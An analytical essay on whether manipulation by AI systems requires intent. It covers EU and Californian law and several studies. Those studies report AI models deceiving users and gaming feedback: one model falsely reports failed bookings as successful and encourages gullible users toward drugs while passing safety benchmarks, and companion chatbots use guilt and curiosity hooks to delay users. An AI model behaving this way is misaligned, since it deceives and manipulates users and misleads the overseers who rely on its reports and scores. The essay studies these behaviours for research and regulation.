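Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The first draft, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and applying the ban if distortion was either the objective or the effect. The final text kept both changes, so it contains a word that suggests intent, "purposefully", and a phrase that seems to make intent unnecessary.

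The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
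4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The reminder company uses its software, but it might deny that the optimising system is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Separate Commission guidelines exclude some very simple statistical programs, and the company could argue that the optimising system is one of these because it only compares two return rates. The text generator would be harder to exclude, so this defence probably wouldn't help the company much.

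The second condition may be met even though nobody at the company chose guilt on purpose. The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. It adds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because they earn it better ratings from users. Something close to the latter happened when OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it flatter people.

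An objective aim of this kind resembles the function that Klenk attributes to software and is not a state of mind. It would let a regulator call the optimising system's choice purposeful. The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the system's provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. Text B does not seem incidental, because it meets Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition, which excludes much the same cases as the Commission's exemption.

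If none of the user's friends had asked about her, the regulator could also rely on the word "deceptive". The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate type, defined as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. It says that a system may also learn these techniques simply because they improve its performance. A chatbot's accidental errors would not normally count, at least if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards.

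This is a generous reading of "purposefully", and a court may reject it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A company could argue that legislators must have included the word to exclude something, most obviously techniques that nobody chose. The regulator could answer that the word still excludes incidental effects. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives each side some support. It states that a provider need not have intended significant harm, but also that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors beyond the provider's control. The second point would seem unnecessary if intention were irrelevant.

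The third condition is less favourable to the users because it requires the impairment to be substantial. The users who returned but would have ignored text A may well have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it is much less clear that one false or exaggerated sentence substantially reduced their ability to decide. Regulators are supposed to judge how a reasonably attentive, average member of the targeted group would respond, so the 840 people who stayed away do not settle the question. The company cannot defend itself by pointing to its innocent aim, however, because the European Commission says that intent is sufficient but not necessary for this condition.

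Recital 29 also covers people who are aware of an influence but cannot control or resist it, which would let the ban apply to pressure as well as to hidden influence. The company therefore could not defend itself by saying that users saw the message and recognised it as a guilt trip.

The reminder case does not meet the last condition, because a user who goes back to the app for half an hour over a misunderstanding about her friends has suffered no significant harm. The Commission's criteria include the severity of the harm, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the effects last. But the Commission says that the effect on each individual must also be material and significant, so the number of users text B brings back is not enough by itself. This requirement largely excludes the small but widespread effects that worry Benn and Lazar.

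The Commission's examples support this. A companion chatbot that seems human in order to keep people engaged is outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, but one that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could be banned. A regulator would have a much stronger case if an optimising system learnt to send text B to someone who was already neglecting her sleep and job because of the app.

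The European Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took measures to prevent it, which it treats as particularly relevant to whether the harm was reasonably likely. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The provider meant to keep people healthy, but the ban would still apply because the provider took no suitable precautions against a danger it could have expected. A provider that had tested the chatbot carefully would be in a better position, even if a few users received the same advice. The guidelines therefore combine an effect on the target with a standard of care for the company, although they begin with a word that seems to be about purpose.

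The Commission also reads the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Legislators would understandably not want to impose such fines for every guilt-inducing notification. But the harm condition leaves most influences that people call manipulative to other laws.

As of December 2026, regulators do not seem to have punished anyone under the manipulation ban. In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, but according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the proceedings concerned data protection law, including what the company had told users about their data. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act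 Investigatory Powers*, these concerned the safety of general-purpose models and the data used to train them. So nobody knows yet whether a court would accept the Commission's reading of "purposefully".

### Dark patterns

Laws about dark patterns, meaning interfaces that impair people's choices, usually have a lower threshold. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not require significant harm. Recital 67 describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair this ability "either on purpose or in effect".

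Anyone who thinks that manipulation proper requires intent could use the word "otherwise" to say that the manager manipulates her users, while the optimising system "otherwise" impairs their decisions. The article in effect has a second category for manipulation-like influence, but both categories have the same legal consequences, so a regulator never has to choose between them.

The article covers less than its wording suggests. It applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It therefore probably excludes a misleading message that a company sends to win back a customer. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, but classified it as a search engine, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT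 Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026). OpenAI must now assess risks to users' mental well-being, among other things, but being classified as a search engine does not by itself bring ChatGPT under a rule for platforms.

The law on unfair commercial practices may help a user who receives text B more than either Act does. The 2005 directive prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. A court can order a trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. In 2015 the Court of Justice applied the directive to a Hungarian cable company that had given a single customer wrong information about the period his bill covered, apparently through an administrative error. If no friends had asked after the user, text B would be misleading in the same way, and the company that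 sent it could not defend itself by showing that a program had picked the text.

The directive gives less protection to a user whose friends really had asked about her. She would have to show, for instance, that the company used undue influence or harassment, and a single reproachful reminder might not amount to either. Laws that don't require intent seem to cover falsehood more easily than emotional pressure.

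California gives more guidance than these laws on how to treat evidence of intent. Under its privacy statute, agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not consent. Under the regulations, an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The business's intent is a factor but is not decisive. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does nothing. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business.

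In September 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency emphasised in an enforcement advisory that dark patterns are about effect rather than intent. It advised businesses to check, for example, whether refusing a use of personal information takes longer than accepting it, which a regulator can test by counting clicks. In March 2025 the agency fined American Honda Motor $632,500 for several breaches of the law, including a cookie menu that required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them all.

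Suppose a company needs a user's consent under California law to access her address book, and an optimising system has written the request, "Don't shut your friends out again". The company cannot defend the consent it recorded when users pressed "Allow" merely by saying that nobody meant to make them feel guilty. The user still has to show that the wording substantially impaired her choice, and she cannot do this by counting clicks. But the rule on deliberate ignorance at least gives firms less incentive to avoid reading the texts their systems select.

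### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. The European Parliament and national governments may still change it. Article 10(1), as quoted by EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The wording is close to that of the Digital Services Act, but the prohibition would apply to every trader with an online interface.

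The reminder case would fit this proposal better than it fits the AI Act. It would be enough to show that the message was likely to manipulate or distort, without proving that it worked or caused significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which this branch of law protects. Returning to a service would presumably count too, even if a company objected that opening a free app is not economic behaviour.

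According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), Article 34 would also let a court or regulator require a business to provide evidence of how a practice is designed, how it operates and how it affects consumers, and a refusal could count against the business. A regulator could ask the reminder company for both texts and their return rates, though it would still need other evidence that text B worked through guilt.

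The proposal avoids some of these difficulties by naming particular designs. It includes a blacklist of dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. If a trader used a listed design, its effect on anybody's reasoning would be irrelevant. But an optimising system can find new wordings much faster than officials can describe them, so a list cannot replace the general prohibition.

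Article 17 would instead let adults switch off several engagement features, including notifications unconnected to their own activity, though Legal 500 notes an exemption for traders covered by a separate proposal on children's safety. If the reminder app had such a switch, a user could block text B without proving that it was manipulative. Depending on what "unconnected" means, she might also lose text A, the notice of two new messages. The article applies to types of feature, so it does not distinguish a guilt trip from useful information.

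Some critics think an off switch leaves too much to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still makes them do the work. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports similar criticism from members of the European Parliament. Kathleen Van Brempt said that a switch hidden in the settings places the responsibility on users, although the apps are designed to undermine their choices. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them. The objection seems reasonable, because someone who keeps returning to an app out of guilt may be among the last to look for the switch. But requiring agreement would help only if the company could not obtain it with another message like text B.

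The Commission has meanwhile used existing law against similar features. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act.

### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that many legal rules, such as those on defamation, make liability depend on somebody's state of mind. They argue that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. Where liability requires intent, a company might therefore escape it by using software for work that an employee would otherwise have done.

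They propose holding AI systems to objective standards, which in practice means holding the people and companies behind them to those standards. The law can presume that someone intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The law already uses these approaches. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective kettle even though the kettle has no intentions.

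Ayres and Balkin use defamation to argue that software should not get the same protection as people. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. A chatbot cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin think it is better to treat its false statements like design defects in a product, and to give everyone who helped make it a reason to reduce the risk.

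On this approach, the reminder company would be answerable for a risk it could have foreseen. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) support this in *Digital Fairness Act*, saying that manipulative designs "predictably stem" from engagement-based business models. A reasonable company would have looked at the winning text. If the company had screened every text carefully and text B had still got through, it would have met a standard of reasonable care but might be liable under a strict standard. Legislators can choose between these standards without deciding whether software has aims. The responsibility gap does not prevent them from doing so, because liability for a faulty product does not require that anyone be to blame.

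The proposal is difficult to apply to manipulation, however. We can say what is wrong with a defamatory statement without mentioning the speaker's state of mind, since it is false and damages someone's reputation. The law can therefore require a company to take reasonable care to avoid producing such statements. But if manipulation proper requires intent, without intent there is no manipulation for a careful company to avoid. The law first has to specify some other result to avoid, such as a false belief or an impaired decision, and an objective standard cannot do this by itself.

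Ayres and Balkin could rightly reply that legislators specify such results all the time, as they did with misleading signals in financial markets. But a legislator who accepts the third answer then has to write two rules, one for manipulation proper and one for software behaviour that resembles it. If the rules have different penalties or standards of proof, companies will argue about which one applies, and they may prefer to have software choose the messages that would look worst if an employee had chosen them. A legislator can avoid this by giving both rules the same consequences, as the Digital Services Act does, but then the distinction hardly matters in deciding who has broken the law.

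A statute that drops intent has only one category to define, but it has to narrow that category in some other way. The AI Act uses a test of significant harm, which excludes text B and many other influences that people reasonably dislike. The laws on dark patterns rely mainly on impaired choice, which lets them cover smaller wrongs but leaves regulators to decide when an emotional appeal impairs choice. Philosophers who want a concept of manipulation that regulators can apply without examining anyone's mind also have to narrow it by something other than intent.

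Intent can still affect the penalty. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. If text B caused significant harm, the manager's company could therefore expect a larger fine than a company whose developers had never read the message. That difference seems fair if the developers were merely careless, but a firm that avoided reading its messages to get a smaller fine would not deserve one.

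## What the distinction does in research on AI systems

A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot manipulates people needs a rule she can apply to thousands of conversations, whereas a regulator can hear arguments about one company's messages. If the rule requires intent, the researcher has to find out more about each conversation and will probably count fewer cases of manipulation.

### Four dimensions of manipulation

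In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) considered how researchers might measure manipulation by systems whose designers never intended it. They described four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but did not settle on a definition. Each dimension calls for different evidence.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise the score it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. In the reminder case, arrows would run from the message to the user's guilt, from her guilt to her return, and from her return to the system's score. Because this path passes through guilt, the system has an incentive to cause guilt. But this evidence comes from how people set the system up, so it cannot show that the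 system acts on the incentive. The system might have too little data to learn that guilt brings users back, or it might settle on a less effective message.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this leaves open whether the system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern of manipulation from a manipulative message that a system produces by chance. One method they discuss, which resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts.

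Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but they may not know, and a question such as "Did the app try to make you feel guilty?" encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. But understanding does not always protect people, as Klenk's example of Zaire and the baby advertisements shows.

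To measure harm, a researcher has to compare what happened to a user with what would otherwise have happened, and several comparisons may be reasonable. Text B brings back 60 more people in every thousand than text A, but the figure would probably be larger if text B were compared with sending no message. The researcher also has to decide which of those visits were bad for the people who made them. She cannot avoid that decision by counting all influence as manipulation, because a program that picks maths exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe.

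Carroll and colleagues found problems with definitions of manipulation that include intent and with those that leave it out. A definition that includes intent needs a way to measure it, and researchers had not agreed on one. A definition without intent may count a system as manipulative if it does something manipulative once while trying out actions at random, even if it never does it again. The first thousand people who received text B are a similar case, since the optimising system was still experimenting when it sent them the text.

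### A model trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it has an incentive to manipulate. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its makers had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Some users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist, and others wanted help booking a ticket, advice about trying something risky, or answers to political questions.

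Within a few rounds of training, the model was behaving harmfully in all of these settings. For example, the model learnt to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. It also learnt to encourage users who said they were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

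Most real people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran another version of the therapy conversations in which only some users did. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users fitted this description, the model learnt to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice.

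Average rates can hide this behaviour. If such a model talked to 1,000 people and manipulated the 20 gullible ones and no one else, its overall rate would be 2 per cent. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2 per cent gullible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and for telling users what they want to hear.

The experiment is good evidence that the model learned to respond to an incentive. The original model rarely behaved in these ways, and training reinforced the behaviour because it raised the simulated users' ratings, so the behaviour seems to meet Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition. But the experiment does not show an effect on people, because no people took part. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on similar ratings, and the updated model flattered users, which suggests that the problem can occur outside simulations.

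It is less clear whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often planned to deceive her for her own benefit. They say this would look like evidence of "intent" if the written reasoning reflected the real process, but warn that it may not. The model also replied differently to versions of the same user that differed only in character traits. It may have been working out what would please each version, or it may have learned two habits that different traits triggered. It might help to separate these explanations if researchers told the model that the user would approve of any reply and checked whether it stopped encouraging her.

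Williams and colleagues use the word "manipulation" outright, but their general term for getting good ratings by harmful means is "feedback gaming". They rejected an older term, "feedback tampering", because it suggested deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a user's values. Like Nyholm's "manipulation-like", "feedback gaming" describes a harmful influence whether or not anyone intended it. But it has a clearer test, because a researcher can check what the model did and what rating it received.

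### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies widely used apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Users of these apps often say goodbye before they leave, and the paper reports farewells in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of the conversations in three collections. A farewell shows that the user is about to go, which gives the app a chance to delay her.

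To find out how the apps respond to a farewell, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After GPT-4o had exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies contained at least one of six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the chatbot would suffer without her. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed to support users' well-being, and none of its 200 replies contained any of the tactics.

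These figures describe only what the chatbots wrote, so the researchers also ran experiments to measure its effect on people. In one, 1,161 participants talked for fifteen minutes to a chatbot the researchers had built. When the participants said goodbye, the chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the apps. After the plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the plain farewell did.

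Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is strong evidence that the tactics delay people. But they found no sign that guilt explained why anyone stayed, even though one of the replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", looks like a guilt trip. Curiosity seemed to explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing, and anger helped to explain why people wrote more for all five tactics. The researchers suggest that fifteen minutes may be too short for people to start feeling guilty about a chatbot. Someone who studies a real app has to check whether guilt influenced users, whereas in the reminder case we can stipulate that they came back out of guilt.

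Even the extra messages are hard to interpret. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied after one of the tactics, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. Many of the people who replied were just being polite. A company that measured only messages and minutes would record these people as more engaged.

Complaints are not a reliable measure either. In another experiment, participants who read the same replies rated the promise of one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest, as more manipulative than a neutral reply. But it was among the tactics least likely to cause the company trouble, because it didn't make participants significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable.

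De Freitas and colleagues call these tactics manipulation outright, and describe them as attempts to override a user's intention to leave. But classifying the replies could not show that anyone was attempting this. The companies have an incentive to keep people talking, because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, but the researchers leave open whether the behaviour came from training or from the developers' instructions, and whether the designers knew about it.

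Some of the chatbots may also have been playing a character. The researchers chose popular characters at random on three of the apps, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters. A possessive character who grabs the user by the arm may be behaving as its author wanted, or as such characters behave in romantic fiction. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but not that the other companies chose them, because the apps differ in many other ways. The study therefore establishes that the tactics affect people and that companies have a commercial incentive to use them, but it doesn't establish intent or a link between the incentive and the chatbots' replies.

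### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind

In September of the same year, Google DeepMind (2025) added a risk level for "harmful manipulation" to its framework for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level concerns models with manipulative capabilities that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory.

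"Misuse" suggests that a person is using the model as a tool for some purpose. The word fits a propagandist who uses a chatbot to influence voters, but it fits less well when a chatbot has learnt to make people feel guilty because guilt raised its score. The level is still relevant to the second chatbot, because a model that is good at changing beliefs for a propagandist would probably also be good at changing them to raise a score.

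In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the company's researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, which the researchers had told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

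The researchers distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. To measure efficacy, they recorded whether people changed their beliefs and whether they would then do things such as sign a petition or give up some of their payment. They looked for effects much smaller than the EU AI Act's threshold of significant harm, partly because it would be unethical to cause such harm in an experiment.

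Using more manipulative cues did not reliably make the model more effective. In the policy conversations, both versions of Gemini changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. In the health conversations, the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, while speaking ill of other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. Still, they suggest that someone who only counted appeals to guilt could rate a less persuasive model as more dangerous than a more persuasive one.

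Akbulut and colleagues call the behaviour manipulation outright, and their definition includes deliberately undermining honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Their measurements don't test whether the model acted deliberately, since the researchers gave it its hidden goal. They also call their measure of efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative", because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments. The study therefore shows that the conversations had effects and that the model used manipulative cues, but not that the cues caused the effects.

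The 8.8 per cent figure comes closest to measuring what the model does when nobody asks it to manipulate, and it suggests that giving the model a goal can be enough to produce manipulative language. But everyone who talked to Gemini in these experiments talked to a version with a goal, so the figure may partly reflect how the model usually talks about politics.

Other evaluations also separate attempts from effects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models try to persuade people of harmful or conspiratorial claims, whether or not anyone would be persuaded. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, and measures its effect by changes in the user's beliefs. The definition seems to require an aim, but a change in belief cannot show that the model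 had one. The researchers could infer the aim from having set the model up to manipulate, which is not possible with an ordinary app.

### One set of conversations, three rates

Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 conversations between an app's chatbot and users who want to close their accounts. The chatbot uses a guilt-inducing phrase in 120 of them. In 80 of these, the phrase leads the user to keep an account that they would otherwise have closed. In 30 of those 80, the chatbot would have left out the phrase if the user had been certain to stay without it. The rate of manipulation is 12 per cent if the researcher counts every conversation with such a phrase, 8 per cent if she counts only those in which the phrase changes the user's choice, and 3 per cent if she also requires intent in roughly Ward's sense.

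She can find the 120 phrases by reading the conversations, although she has to decide what counts as guilt-inducing. The figure of 80 is harder to establish because she cannot see the same user decide both with and without the phrase. She could remove the phrase at random from some of the conversations in which the chatbot was about to use it. If 100 of every 120 users stayed when they saw the phrase, and 20 of every 120 stayed when they didn't see it, the difference would be 80. But the phrase might have kept 90 people who would have left and driven away 10 who would have stayed. The difference would still be 80, although the phrase would have changed 100 choices.

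The figure of 30 is easier in one respect, because she can rerun the chatbot from the same point in a conversation. She could tell it that the user has already decided to stay, and see whether it drops the phrase. But the new information might affect its reply for some other reason, as in GPT-4's explosives test. The chatbot may also drop the phrase in only some runs, so she would have to decide how often it must drop the phrase before she calls the phrase intentional.

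The 3 per cent figure also leaves out intentional attempts that failed. Noggle and Baron both focus on what a manipulator is trying to do, and a person can act manipulatively without succeeding. If the chatbot would have dropped the phrase in 15 of the 40 conversations where it made no difference, there would be 45 intentional attempts, or 4.5 per cent.

A researcher who accepts the third answer doesn't have to choose a single figure. She could report that 3 per cent of the conversations contained successful manipulation proper and another 5 per cent contained manipulation-like influence that also changed a choice. This is more informative than either 3 or 8 per cent alone. The danger is that people will repeat only the smaller figure, the one labelled "manipulation".

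The definition can also change which of two systems looks worse. Suppose another chatbot uses guilt-inducing phrases in only 60 of 1,000 conversations, but chooses them more carefully. The phrases change the user's choice in 50 of those conversations, and in 45 of the 50 the chatbot would have dropped the phrase if the outcome had been certain.

| What the researcher counts | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
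|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing phrases | 12% | 6% |
| Phrases that change the user's choice | 8% | 5% |
| Phrases that change the choice and that the chatbot would have dropped if the outcome had been certain | 3% | 4.5% |

The second chatbot seems half as manipulative as the first if we count phrases, but one and a half times as manipulative if we require both success and intent. A company that chose the definition after seeing the results could make either chatbot look better, so researchers should publish all three counts where they can.

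### What engineers would have to fix

If researchers require intent, they leave out the 50 users who kept their accounts because of a phrase that the first chatbot was not using to keep them. These users have lost as much as the other 30. Requiring intent also makes it easy to mistake a lack of proof for a lack of manipulation. If nobody can agree on how to test a model for intent, its developers can truthfully say that no one has shown that it manipulates anybody, however many people its messages affect.

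Leaving intent out creates a different problem. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways a language model might come to manipulate people. It might imitate manipulative passages in its training data, such as dialogue from novels, or learn from people's feedback that manipulation earns approval. A guilt trip learned from fiction may be identical to one that training reinforced because it worked, and someone who counts phrases or effects will count them together.

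But they may need different remedies. If the chatbot is imitating a clingy character, its developers may be able to fix the problem by rewriting the character. If training rewards the chatbot for keeping people talking, removing one phrase leaves the reward in place. Williams and colleagues kept the reward but used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learnt to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

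This suggests an experiment that does not require deciding whether a model has intentions. Developers could block a guilt-inducing phrase, continue training, and see whether the model finds another way to keep people from leaving. If it does, the reward is probably sustaining the behaviour, and they need to change the reward. If it doesn't, imitation is a more likely explanation. The experiment would not reveal where the phrase first came from, since a model may produce it by imitation and then keep it because training rewards it. But developers usually need to know what will make the behaviour continue, which is also what Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition is about.

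Developers would also need to test an agent that plans in words for something like intent. If they forbid it to mention guilt, it may find, within the same conversation and without further training, another way to keep the user from leaving.
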